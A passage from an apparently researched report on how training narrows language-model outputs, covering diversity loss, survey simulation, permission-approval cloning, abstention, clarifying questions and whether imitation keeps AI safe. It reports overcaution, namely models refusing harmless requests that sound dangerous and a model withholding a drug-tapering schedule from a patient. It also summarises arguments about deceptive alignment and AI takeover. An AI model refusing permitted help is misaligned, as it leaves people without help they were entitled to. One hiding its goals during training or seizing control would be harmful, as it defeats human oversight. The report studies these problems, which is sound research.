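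The estimates of α also need converting before they can be used in the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The power is then about 1.06 if β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, and 6.7 if β is 0.001, so typicality bias could be a minor influence or a dominant one.

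### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes contains several jokes rather than the one particular joke it would give if asked for one.

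They tested this prompt, which they call Verbalized Sampling, on 100 requests each for poems, stories and jokes. The table shows average diversity across several models, on a scale from 0, where all answers have the same meaning, to 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
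| Five answers with probabilities, after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for probabilities helped, but asking for five answers alone produced 59% to 89% of the improvement from the first row to the third. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, found that a plain request for all answers outperformed the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the Verbalized Sampling prompt, at up to 100 answers per question. Much of this difference came from where the instruction appeared. The plain request scored 76.3% when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), as the Verbalized Sampling prompt was.

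Verbalized Sampling also brought back some less typical human behavior. In one test, one model asked others, which were playing people, to donate to charity. At each turn, the model playing the person wrote several possible replies and gave each a probability, and the software chose one. The simulated donations were closer to real participants' donations than with ordinary prompting, and some of the simulated people resisted or changed their minds.

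Zhang and colleagues report that the prompt recovered 66.8% of the pretrained model's diversity in creative writing. Preference training apparently leaves much of the variety in the model but makes it hard to reach with an ordinary request. The prompt produces longer outputs, which take more time and computing power, and it sometimes leads less capable models to write worse answers. The tests measured variety, but an agent that offers a wider range of actions doesn't necessarily choose the rare one when it is needed.

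### Does fine-tuning preserve variety?

Two earlier studies, both cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, attribute most of the loss of diversity to preference training. Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. Kirk and colleagues found less diversity after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after fine-tuning alone. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Kirk and colleagues saw this effect in summarizing and found no meaningful difference in following instructions.

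In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) found that fine-tuning alone can cause a severe loss of variety. They trained Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants: one with 15 cells, one on the corners of two joined cubes, and one on a five-by-five board. A program can work out the best moves in these games, so the researchers could measure accuracy and variety separately.

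They collected positions from random play and used a search program to label the best moves. One training set always showed the same best move for a position, even if others were equally good. Another showed all the best moves. Both sets contained the same positions and the same number of examples, and each came in two versions, one with only the move and one with written reasoning before it.

Sha and colleagues tested the models on 200 positions from each game, half of them new, and had each model choose a move eight times per position. They measured variety as entropy, which is 0 bits if a model always plays the same move and 1 bit if it splits its choices evenly between two. Training on single moves with reasoning brought entropy close to zero, even though several moves were often equally good. Training on all the best moves with reasoning gave similar accuracy on the training positions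 and clearly more variety.

A more accurate model has to lose some variety because it avoids bad moves. To allow for this, Sha and colleagues calculated the highest entropy possible at each level of accuracy. For example, if two of five legal moves are best, a model that plays a best move 90% of the time can reach at most 1.53 bits. Models trained on single moves fell well below this limit early in training, often long before they became accurate.

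Raising the temperature did little to reverse the loss of entropy. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of whole games by 0.73 for the original model, compared with 0.09 for the model fine-tuned on single moves.

Like fine-tuning, written reasoning and prompt optimization narrowed play. Across all the models, reasoning lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without improving accuracy. Sha and colleagues suggest that reasoning reinforces a slight initial preference for one move. They also used an automatic method to find a better prompt for the original model. With the new prompt, its 200 games against a simple opponent followed six different paths, down from 96.

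On the training positions, the collapse after fine-tuning on single moves doesn't meet this report's definition of action collapse. The demonstrator always played the same move in a given position, so a model that does the same is copying it perfectly. If an expert has several good options but always demonstrates the same one, a clone learns only that one. On new positions, the models had no demonstrated move to copy, and the narrowing does go beyond what the demonstrator showed.

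### How the gap shrinks with more data

Skobelev and colleagues asked what happens when the examples do vary. They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, this is

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

One measure of mode collapse divides the model's collision probability, the chance that two independent samples match, by that of the people or other source it is meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means that the model's answers vary too much. If people in identical-looking situations continue 70% of the time and stop 30% of the time, their collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that splits 90/10 has a collision probability of 0.82, so the ratio is 1.41.

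They then prove that fine-tuning can't leave a large gap if it fits the target well. With p for the target and q for the model,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The right side contains the forward KL divergence. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. As better training brings the divergence toward zero, this difference also approaches zero.

With limited data, random error tends to reduce variety. Suppose people split 50/50 between two actions, but small samples lead half of the trained models to a 60/40 split and the other half to 40/60. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability (the chance that two samples from it match) of 0.52 instead of 0.50. A model can also end up with too much variety if it spreads its probability too widely before training and there isn't enough data to correct it.

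To measure these effects, Skobelev and colleagues created two artificial languages in which they knew the exact probability of every next token. For each language, they trained 10,000 small GPT models, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one language, the models started from random settings, and their outputs varied too much with the smallest datasets and too little with most of the others. In the other, training started from a model that already favored a few common tokens, and the trained models usually showed mode collapse. In both languages, the variety of the models' outputs came closer to the correct level as the amount of data grew.

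They also fine-tuned four existing models on programs that people had written to solve coding problems. Exact copies of a program are rare, so they compared the structure of the code instead. Before fine-tuning, the typical ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models too repetitive. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, all four were closer to 1. The same happened with answers to opinion surveys, although small datasets at first made one model more repetitive.

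This is more consistent with the board-game results than the two papers' titles suggest. Fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's outputs toward the variety of its training examples, which was high in the human programs and zero in the single-move data.

A model can have a collision ratio close to 1 and still lose most of the rare actions. If people stop 4% of the time and a model stops only 1% of the time, the model has lost three-quarters of the stops. Its collision probability is 0.980, compared with 0.923 for people, so the ratio is 1.06. Even a model that never stops has a ratio of only 1.08. The measure squares the probabilities, so common actions dominate it.

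### One family of models, stage by stage

The best evidence on which training stages reduce variety comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from each stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these versions on 15 tasks, including summarizing, mathematics, programming and story writing. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. In the table, each change is a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

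| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both lost the most diversity during fine-tuning, contrary to the view that fine-tuning preserves it. The training examples probably explain much of this loss. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, so it may have been imitating a narrow source quite accurately.

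The Instruct figure is more surprising, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. Training on examples from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left.

RL-Zero, which learned from rewards without the fine-tuning and DPO stages, kept at least 71% of its diversity on each of the 15 tasks. Many of those tasks were unlike the ones it was rewarded for, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. In Instruct, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the original diversity on a set of grade-school math problems.

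Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the decline remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories had become much more alike. The Think model's wording had become more varied, so a count of different words and phrases would not have shown the change.

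Preventing the Think models from reasoning before they answered didn't restore the diversity of their answers, but in the board games, models usually played more varied moves without reasoning. The two studies measured different things in different models, but reasoning isn't the whole cause of the lost diversity.

Imitation causes part of mode collapse. Pretraining leaves a model with a wide range of outputs, and fine-tuning moves it toward the range in its examples, with some additional error when data are scarce. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a case in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in a model's post-training data. More varied human examples can reduce this narrowing.

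Better fine-tuning examples can't remove the narrowing caused by preference training. Skobelev and colleagues note that typicality bias and the KL-penalized reward narrow a model however much preference data it has, because the narrowing is built into the training target. If a chatbot rarely asks clarifying questions, its developer should therefore measure how often it asks them before and after preference training. If the rate is already low after fine-tuning, better examples may raise it. If the rate falls during preference training, adding fine-tuning examples may achieve little unless the developer also changes the rewards or strengthens the KL penalty.

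## Imitating human judgments: approvals, refusals and dissent

Developers also train models on records of human judgment, such as survey answers, approved requests and rated replies. In many of these records one answer dominates, but much of the value lies in rare answers, such as vetoes, admissions of ignorance and clarifying questions.

### Surveys answered by models

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested whether language models can stand in for people in the World Values Survey, which asks about family, religion, politics and morals. Each model received a description of a real respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, values and trust in others. It was then asked to give that person's answer to a question as a number on a scale. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from six questions and 12 countries.

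Accuracy was the share of answers that matched the respondent's exactly. To measure spread, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the people's answers for each question in each country, then averaged the ratios. A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and 0 means the model gives the same answer for everyone.

Ziaei tested eleven models without survey training and five versions fine-tuned on 15 other questions from the survey. The table follows Llama 3.1 70B through the training stages that turned it into Tulu 3, an openly documented chat model. For the last row, Ziaei fine-tuned the preference-trained version on survey answers.

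| Version | Accuracy | Spread, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, then survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

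General fine-tuning halved the spread and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The pretrained model's answers had varied more than human answers, so some narrowing was desirable, but fine-tuning reduced the spread to well below the human level. Survey training then produced the most accurate model in the study, which kept only half of the human spread. Qwen 3.5 9B kept 73% of the human spread but was only 38.4% accurate. Ziaei calls it unaligned, although it is a chat model and lacks only the survey training.

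These accuracies look less impressive next to simple baselines. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone scores 52.6%. Of the eleven models without survey training, only GPT-4o beat that, with 52.8%. Predicting the most common answer in each person's country scores 63.2%, more than any model, though this baseline has the advantage of using the test answers. Ziaei concludes that fine-tuning moves models toward always giving the majority answer.

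On one question, respondents rated whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The most accurate model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents and was right for 79% of them. But the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Anyone who used the model to find out where people support such violence would wrongly conclude that nobody does.

Keeping half of the human spread isn't necessarily a fault, because the models in these tests always gave their most likely answer, and a short description can't determine a person's answer. Ziaei estimates that a model that always gave the average answer of people with the same description would keep only about 31%. Better evidence of collapse is that when the most accurate model sampled at a temperature of 1, only 3.7% of its answers changed and the spread rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. A well-fitted clone should show nearly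 the full human spread when it samples. The model also kept just 11% of the spread for Nigeria, so it didn't use differences that the descriptions did contain.

The training method may explain part of this. The most accurate model learned from DPO pairs that ranked a respondent's own answer above a different answer from someone else. Suppose 70% of similar people say yes and 30% say no, so that 70% of the pairs favor yes. If Δ is the amount by which training raises the log odds of yes, the DPO loss is lowest when

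1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = 0.7

which gives Δ = ln(7/3) / β. With Ziaei's β of 0.05, that multiplies the odds of yes by about 23 million. Real training stops far short of this, but it pushes in that direction, while the log loss would settle at 70%. In Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO on the survey lowered the spread by 0.11 and supervised fine-tuning by only 0.05.

Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning with a reward based on how common each answer was among people in the same country. The spread fell to 0.21. A model gets the highest reward by always giving the most common answer, so this training doesn't lead it to give each answer as often as people do.

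### Labels that remove dissent

Dissent can also disappear before training starts. When several people judge the same item, developers often keep only the majority's answer as the label. A 70/30 split then becomes 100/0, so a model that fits the labels perfectly assigns zero probability to the minority's answer.

The loss is greater for rarer objections. Suppose five reviewers judge each request independently. If each objects to a certain kind of request 30% of the time, a majority objects in only 16% of cases. If each objects 4% of the time, a majority objects in about one case in 1,700.

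Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (*Learning to vary*, 2025) compared training on majority labels with training on full distributions. They used 55 short texts in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each point. They fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, on the word that actually came next, on the most common guess, or on all the guesses. The table shows how far each model's predictions were from people's guesses in new texts, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. On this measure, a 100/0 split is 0.3 away from a 70/30 split.

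| Training data | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The actual next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two groups of people compared with each other | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Keeping all the guesses clearly helped Mistral but barely helped GPT-2. Majority labels also brought both models closer to people, probably because the most common guess differs between contexts, so the labels still vary. Majority labels from a record of approvals may not vary in this way, because the most common decision may be "approve" in almost every context.

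Training on all the guesses made Mistral worse at completing factual statements that have only one right answer. Disagreement is worth keeping when people have reasons to differ, but a model also has to learn to recognize questions on which they have no reason to.

### Approvals without checking

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, often ask permission before running a command. This produces a large record of human approvals. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests.

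In 10,000 such requests, a clone that always approves would be 97% accurate but make none of the users' 300 refusals.

A perfect clone might not be much safer, because the record includes the user's click but not whether the user read the command. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

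Suppose 20 of the 10,000 requests are dangerous and users catch them at the testers' rate. The users would then refuse about 3 and approve about 17. The other 297 or so refusals would be for other reasons, such as a command that would work but isn't what the user wanted. A clone that learned the users' probabilities exactly would approve 86% of dangerous commands, and under greedy choice it would approve all of them. A clone could therefore match the users' refusals well and still offer little protection against dangerous commands.

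The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, instead of predicting whether the user would approve them. How often it blocks harmless commands also matters. At one company, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate necessary blocks from needless ones.

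Users reject 39% of the plans that the same agent presents for approval. A plan may simply give them more to disagree with, but these decisions probably involve more thought than those on permission requests, which would make them better training data for a model that is supposed to learn judgment. For permission requests, a developer could give more weight to decisions from early in a session, or record whether the user opened the file in question before approving.

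Some decisions are never recorded, because a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off and nearly half of active users have written rules that approve certain commands automatically. The recorded decisions come disproportionately from people who still want to be asked.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

"I don't know" is another rare answer, and scoring can make it rarer. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a wrong guess scores the same as declining to answer, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026).

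Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Every problem had a solution, so "I don't know" was never rewarded. After training, the models hardly ever answered "I don't know" to problems that lacked necessary information, and refusal rates fell by more than 80% in some cases.

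They then made 10% of the training problems unsolvable and rewarded "I don't know" on those. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 90% of unsolvable test problems, compared with 2% after ordinary training. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although this training used only mathematics problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on the unsolvable problems.

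Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had evidently learned to be somewhat selective, because its accuracy on solvable problems fell only from 90% to 85% on a grade-school set and didn't change on a harder one.

Prompts can also raise the rate of abstention, but the added abstentions may have little to do with uncertainty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, twelve versions of small open models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

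With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The models' abstention depended on the wording and hardly at all on the stakes. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by never answering.

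*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar effect in tests with fixed options. Adding "Unknown" to the options on one logic test led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to choose it 42.4% of the time, and the model's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 53.0%. On a set of science questions, it chose "Unknown" only 0.2% of the time.

### Questions that models don't ask

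In many tests, models seldom ask what a vague request means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, now fairly old, on a mix of clear and ambiguous questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When simply asked to answer, they requested clarification in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases. Much of the problem is therefore that models fail to act on ambiguity they can detect, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous.

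One explanation is the training data. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examined two popular datasets, one for supervised fine-tuning and one for preference training. Only 11.83% of examples in the first contained a question from the assistant. In the second, questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred answers and 18.35% of the rejected ones, so training on it discourages asking. When the researchers trained a model on these data, supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on how closely the model matched people in when it asked questions, but the match worsened as preference training continued.

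Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* why raters might reject clarifying questions. Raters usually see only the next reply, and a complete answer based on a guess looks more useful than a question. Majority labels strengthen this preference. If three out of five people who ask about "football" mean the American game, an answer about that game satisfies the majority, while a question could lead to the right answer for all five. This differs from typicality bias because raters may prefer the direct answer even if neither reply is more familiar.

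Their remedy is to judge a question by the answer it leads to. A simulated user replies to the question, the model answers, and the label depends on whether that answer is right for each user. If asking first and answering directly do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. Compared with ordinary preference labels, this raised the models' scores for matching the answers different users wanted by about 5 percentage points.

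Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed information from real requests and tested newer models on them. None of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in more than 11% of cases. The researchers then tried several remedies on Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows how often it asked a question.

| Version | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear | Complete request |
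|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded dialogues | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more questions, but it asked about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. Training made the model both ask more and be selective about when it asked. Most of the improvement came from imitating suitable examples, which suggests that the original model's failure to ask was not an inherent limit of imitation. The simulated users always cooperated, but real users may lose patience.

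A low rate of questions doesn't prove collapse either. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that AI assistants in chat logs sought or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. But people playing the assistant in another dataset also did so in only 2% of their turns. Those conversations concerned simpler tasks, such as bookings, so an AI assistant in open-ended chat probably needs to ask more often. Users' corrections also suggest this, since users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with AI assistants and 3% with human ones.

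### Models that refuse too much

Training can also make a rare judgment too common. Lu, Xu and colleagues showed this for refusals in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

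Refusals made up less than 5% of the examples overall, but they were overrepresented among requests that sounded dangerous, where nearly every example was a refusal. A model that hasn't learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous does best on such data by refusing both.

Lu and colleagues measured how strongly training on one request changes a model's response to another. This influence was high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, and it stayed high throughout training, so training the model to refuse harmful requests also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones. To counter this, they train the model to separate the two kinds internally before training it on any refusals. They report that this reduced needless refusals while preserving most of the safety benefit.

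The form of the examples also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on statements of refusal, the reasons for refusing, and both. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests, and this held as the number of safety examples grew from 256 to 2,048. A reason gives a model something to check a request against, whereas a bare refusal may teach it little more than a phrase to use when a request sounds alarming.

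### What an evaluation should report

As with the supervisor, accuracy alone is a poor measure of the clone. The table applies invented error rates to the record of 10,000 permission requests, 300 of which people refused. The false-alarm rate is the share of requests people approved that the clone refuses.

| Clone | Accuracy | Recall on refusals | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
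| Refuses 3% at random | 94.2% | 3% | 3% |
| Refuses selectively | 97.5% | 80% | 2% |
| Refuses selectively, with more false alarms | 95.5% | 80% | 4% |

The last clone catches 240 of the 300 refusals but still scores below the one that always approves. An evaluation should therefore report the score from always giving the majority answer as a baseline, along with recall on the rare judgment and the false-alarm rate. Even a small false-alarm rate matters when refusals are rare. With a rate of 2%, the third clone refuses 194 requests that people approved, nearly as many as the 240 it refuses correctly.

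Anthropic's planted commands provided an independent standard for measuring recall, because everyone could agree on the right answer in advance. Changing the stakes, as Moon did, is another useful check, since a model whose decisions depend on the stakes should refuse or abstain more when mistakes have worse consequences.

These figures can still hide differences between people. Suppose ten reviewers handle equal shares of the requests. Nine refuse 1% and the tenth, who is more careful, refuses 21%, for an average of 3%. A clone trained on the combined record without the reviewers' names can match that average. But it gives a refusal probability of 10% to a request that the tenth reviewer alone would always refuse, so if it always picks the most likely action, it approves every such request. Comparing the clone with each reviewer separately would reveal the difference.

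Averages can also hide differences between groups. Ziaei's most accurate model kept half of the human spread on average, but it kept 87% for Great Britain and 11% for Nigeria.

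## Does imitating careful people make an AI system safe?

The argument that imitation makes an AI system safe runs as follows:

1. Careful people almost never cause catastrophes.
2. A good imitator of careful people behaves much as they do.
3. A good imitator therefore almost never causes a catastrophe.

Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes a simple imitator, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano considers this protection unusually simple and robust, but he rejects the approach.

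Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue only that an advanced imitator is very unlikely to take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. A system that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, because no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. The system would also be easy to tell apart from a person, and training pushes an advanced imitator toward being indistinguishable from people.

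Their conclusion is easier to defend than the general one because it requires only that the imitator avoid something nobody has ever done. The general conclusion also requires the imitator to do what careful people do.

Both versions depend on whom the system imitates and what it can do. No recording shows how a person would behave with the power to seize total control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train language models on almost all available text, not on one person. Such a model could combine that breadth of knowledge with computer speed and software tools to carry out plans that no individual could. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models. But they warn that a model may predict another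 AI system's output instead of a person's, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Could an imitator develop its own goals?

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous anyway. In three of them, part of the imitator pursues a goal of its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to. He argued that the part of the system making those decisions aims at accurate prediction, and could best achieve it by seizing control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation inside a machine. On the simplest account of what its choices do, they argue, the effects end with that computation, so it would have no reason to try to affect the outside world.

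In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must itself contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree but say that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of their effects. If the routine simulates a person arranging by email to have computers built, it produces a list of emails, which have no effect on the world unless another part of the system sends them.

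The third argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, is that part of the network could imitate people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue its own goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have to regard itself as something that persists from one training step to the next, and that learning to imitate gives it no reason to. They also argue that its only useful contribution during training would be to let the rest of the network imitate people. A constant could do that just as well, so training should gradually put those parameters to better use. They are less sure of this last point because it depends on the design of the network.

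In the other three arguments, the imitator misidentifies what it is imitating. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give weight to the possibility that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler explanation, without such beings, accounts for the same data. Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a model might treat its own past actions as the start of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue it. But a human writing such a story wouldn't know how to take over the real world, so a model imitating that human wouldn't be able to do it either.

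Finally, David Krueger argues that an imitator might learn the rule "achieve this goal optimally" instead of "achieve this goal as a person would", because the first may be simpler. Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. The two rules therefore predict different data, and an advanced imitator should be able to tell them apart.

Krueger's original post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), is more tentative than this summary. He expects a competent imitator to learn the planning behind human decisions only approximately. For example, a person might look only a few steps ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Krueger adds that such errors may be harmless and that he is very unsure how much the problem matters.

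In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online exchange between Cohen and Krueger, Cohen argued that training on recordings of people would quickly rule out dangerously powerful planning, because the people recorded never plan that way. Krueger called this a very good argument but noted that neural networks often learn a general rule before its restrictions. A network might therefore be able to plan for a time without having learned the limits that people put on their plans.

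Research on rare behavior gives Krueger's reply some support. Networks can learn common actions long before rare ones, and recordings may seldom show some limits on human planning, such as a person abandoning a promising plan because it could hurt someone. But the clones in that research stood still, ran red lights or repeated themselves, and none of them planned without limits.

### How a close imitation can miss a rare precaution

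Action collapse is a more direct problem for the second premise, that a good imitator behaves much as careful people do. Training and testing usually measure how closely the imitator matches people on average over all steps, so omitting a rare precaution hardly changes the result.

Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of requiring a certain precaution. When it is necessary, people take it 99% of the time and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. At all other steps, the two behave identically. The imitator's extra log loss when the precaution is necessary is

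0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

which averages out to only 0.0045 nats per step. Yet over 1,000 steps, the imitator's chance of omitting the precaution at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.99)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

compared with about 1% for a person.

To guarantee that the imitator takes the precaution at least 90% of the time, a developer would have to bring the average extra loss below about 0.00007 nats per step. The developer would also have difficulty knowing when training had reached that point, because the loss on recordings includes an unknown amount due to the unpredictability of people's own choices.

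Cohen and Hutter rely on the fact that an imitator that took control of humanity would be easy to tell apart from a person. But an imitator that has lost a precaution behaves exactly like a person until the precaution is needed. If it is needed on an average of one step in 1,000, a test of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of never requiring it.

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argued that small or moderate errors in modeling human values wouldn't be disastrous, because complete indifference to human life would be a very large error. But an imitator can make a very large error about dangers that are rare in the data and still have a small average error.

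Adding a second copy of the imitator as a check would hardly help, because two copies that each take the precaution 1% of the time both miss it in 98% of cases. Two people who each independently miss it 1% of the time both miss it in only one of 10,000 cases.

Christiano rejects the copycat for a different reason, which he illustrates with a robot learning to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks over the pile. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, its best imitation is to fail every time. The reverse KL divergence, for example, is about 3 nats if the robot always fails but infinite if it ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does that. The forward divergence, which behavioral cloning minimizes, is infinite whatever the robot does,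 so it can't be used to choose between policies.

In this example the robot settles on the person's less common outcome, so this isn't action collapse, but the useful behavior still disappears. Cohen replied that an imitator will still learn every human behavior it can. In his view, wanting a robot that just gets the blocks stacked means wanting safe AI that goes beyond imitation.

Christiano underestimates the problem of a user who has information that the copycat lacks. He is less worried about this case because the copycat can predict the user from what it observes. But that prediction averages over everything the user might have known, so a clone that can't see the tail lights of the car in front brakes at the wrong times.

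### When an omission becomes a disaster

Collapse mainly produces errors of omission, where the imitator fails to do something a careful person would have done, whereas seizing control of humanity would be an error of commission, something no careful person would do. Collapse therefore does little to weaken Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, because a policy that falls back on the most common human action is, if anything, less likely to do something unprecedented.

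An AI system that imitates people can choose an ordinary human action at every step and still end up doing something its user would never do. For example, a car that holds its speed is doing what drivers do in most recorded frames, but careful drivers don't hold their speed through a red light and across a busy crossing.

How much harm an omission does depends partly on what would happen if no one acted. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate the benefit or harm of each possible action in 100 real cases where physicians had asked specialists for advice. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of the cases and was at worst a lesser mistake in the rest. Following an AI system's advice risked severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

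Those omissions need not come from imitation. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on medical questions written so that caution and helpfulness conflict. In one, a patient had ten days of an anti-anxiety drug left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and asked how to reduce the dose safely. All five times, Claude Opus 4.6 warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule all five times.

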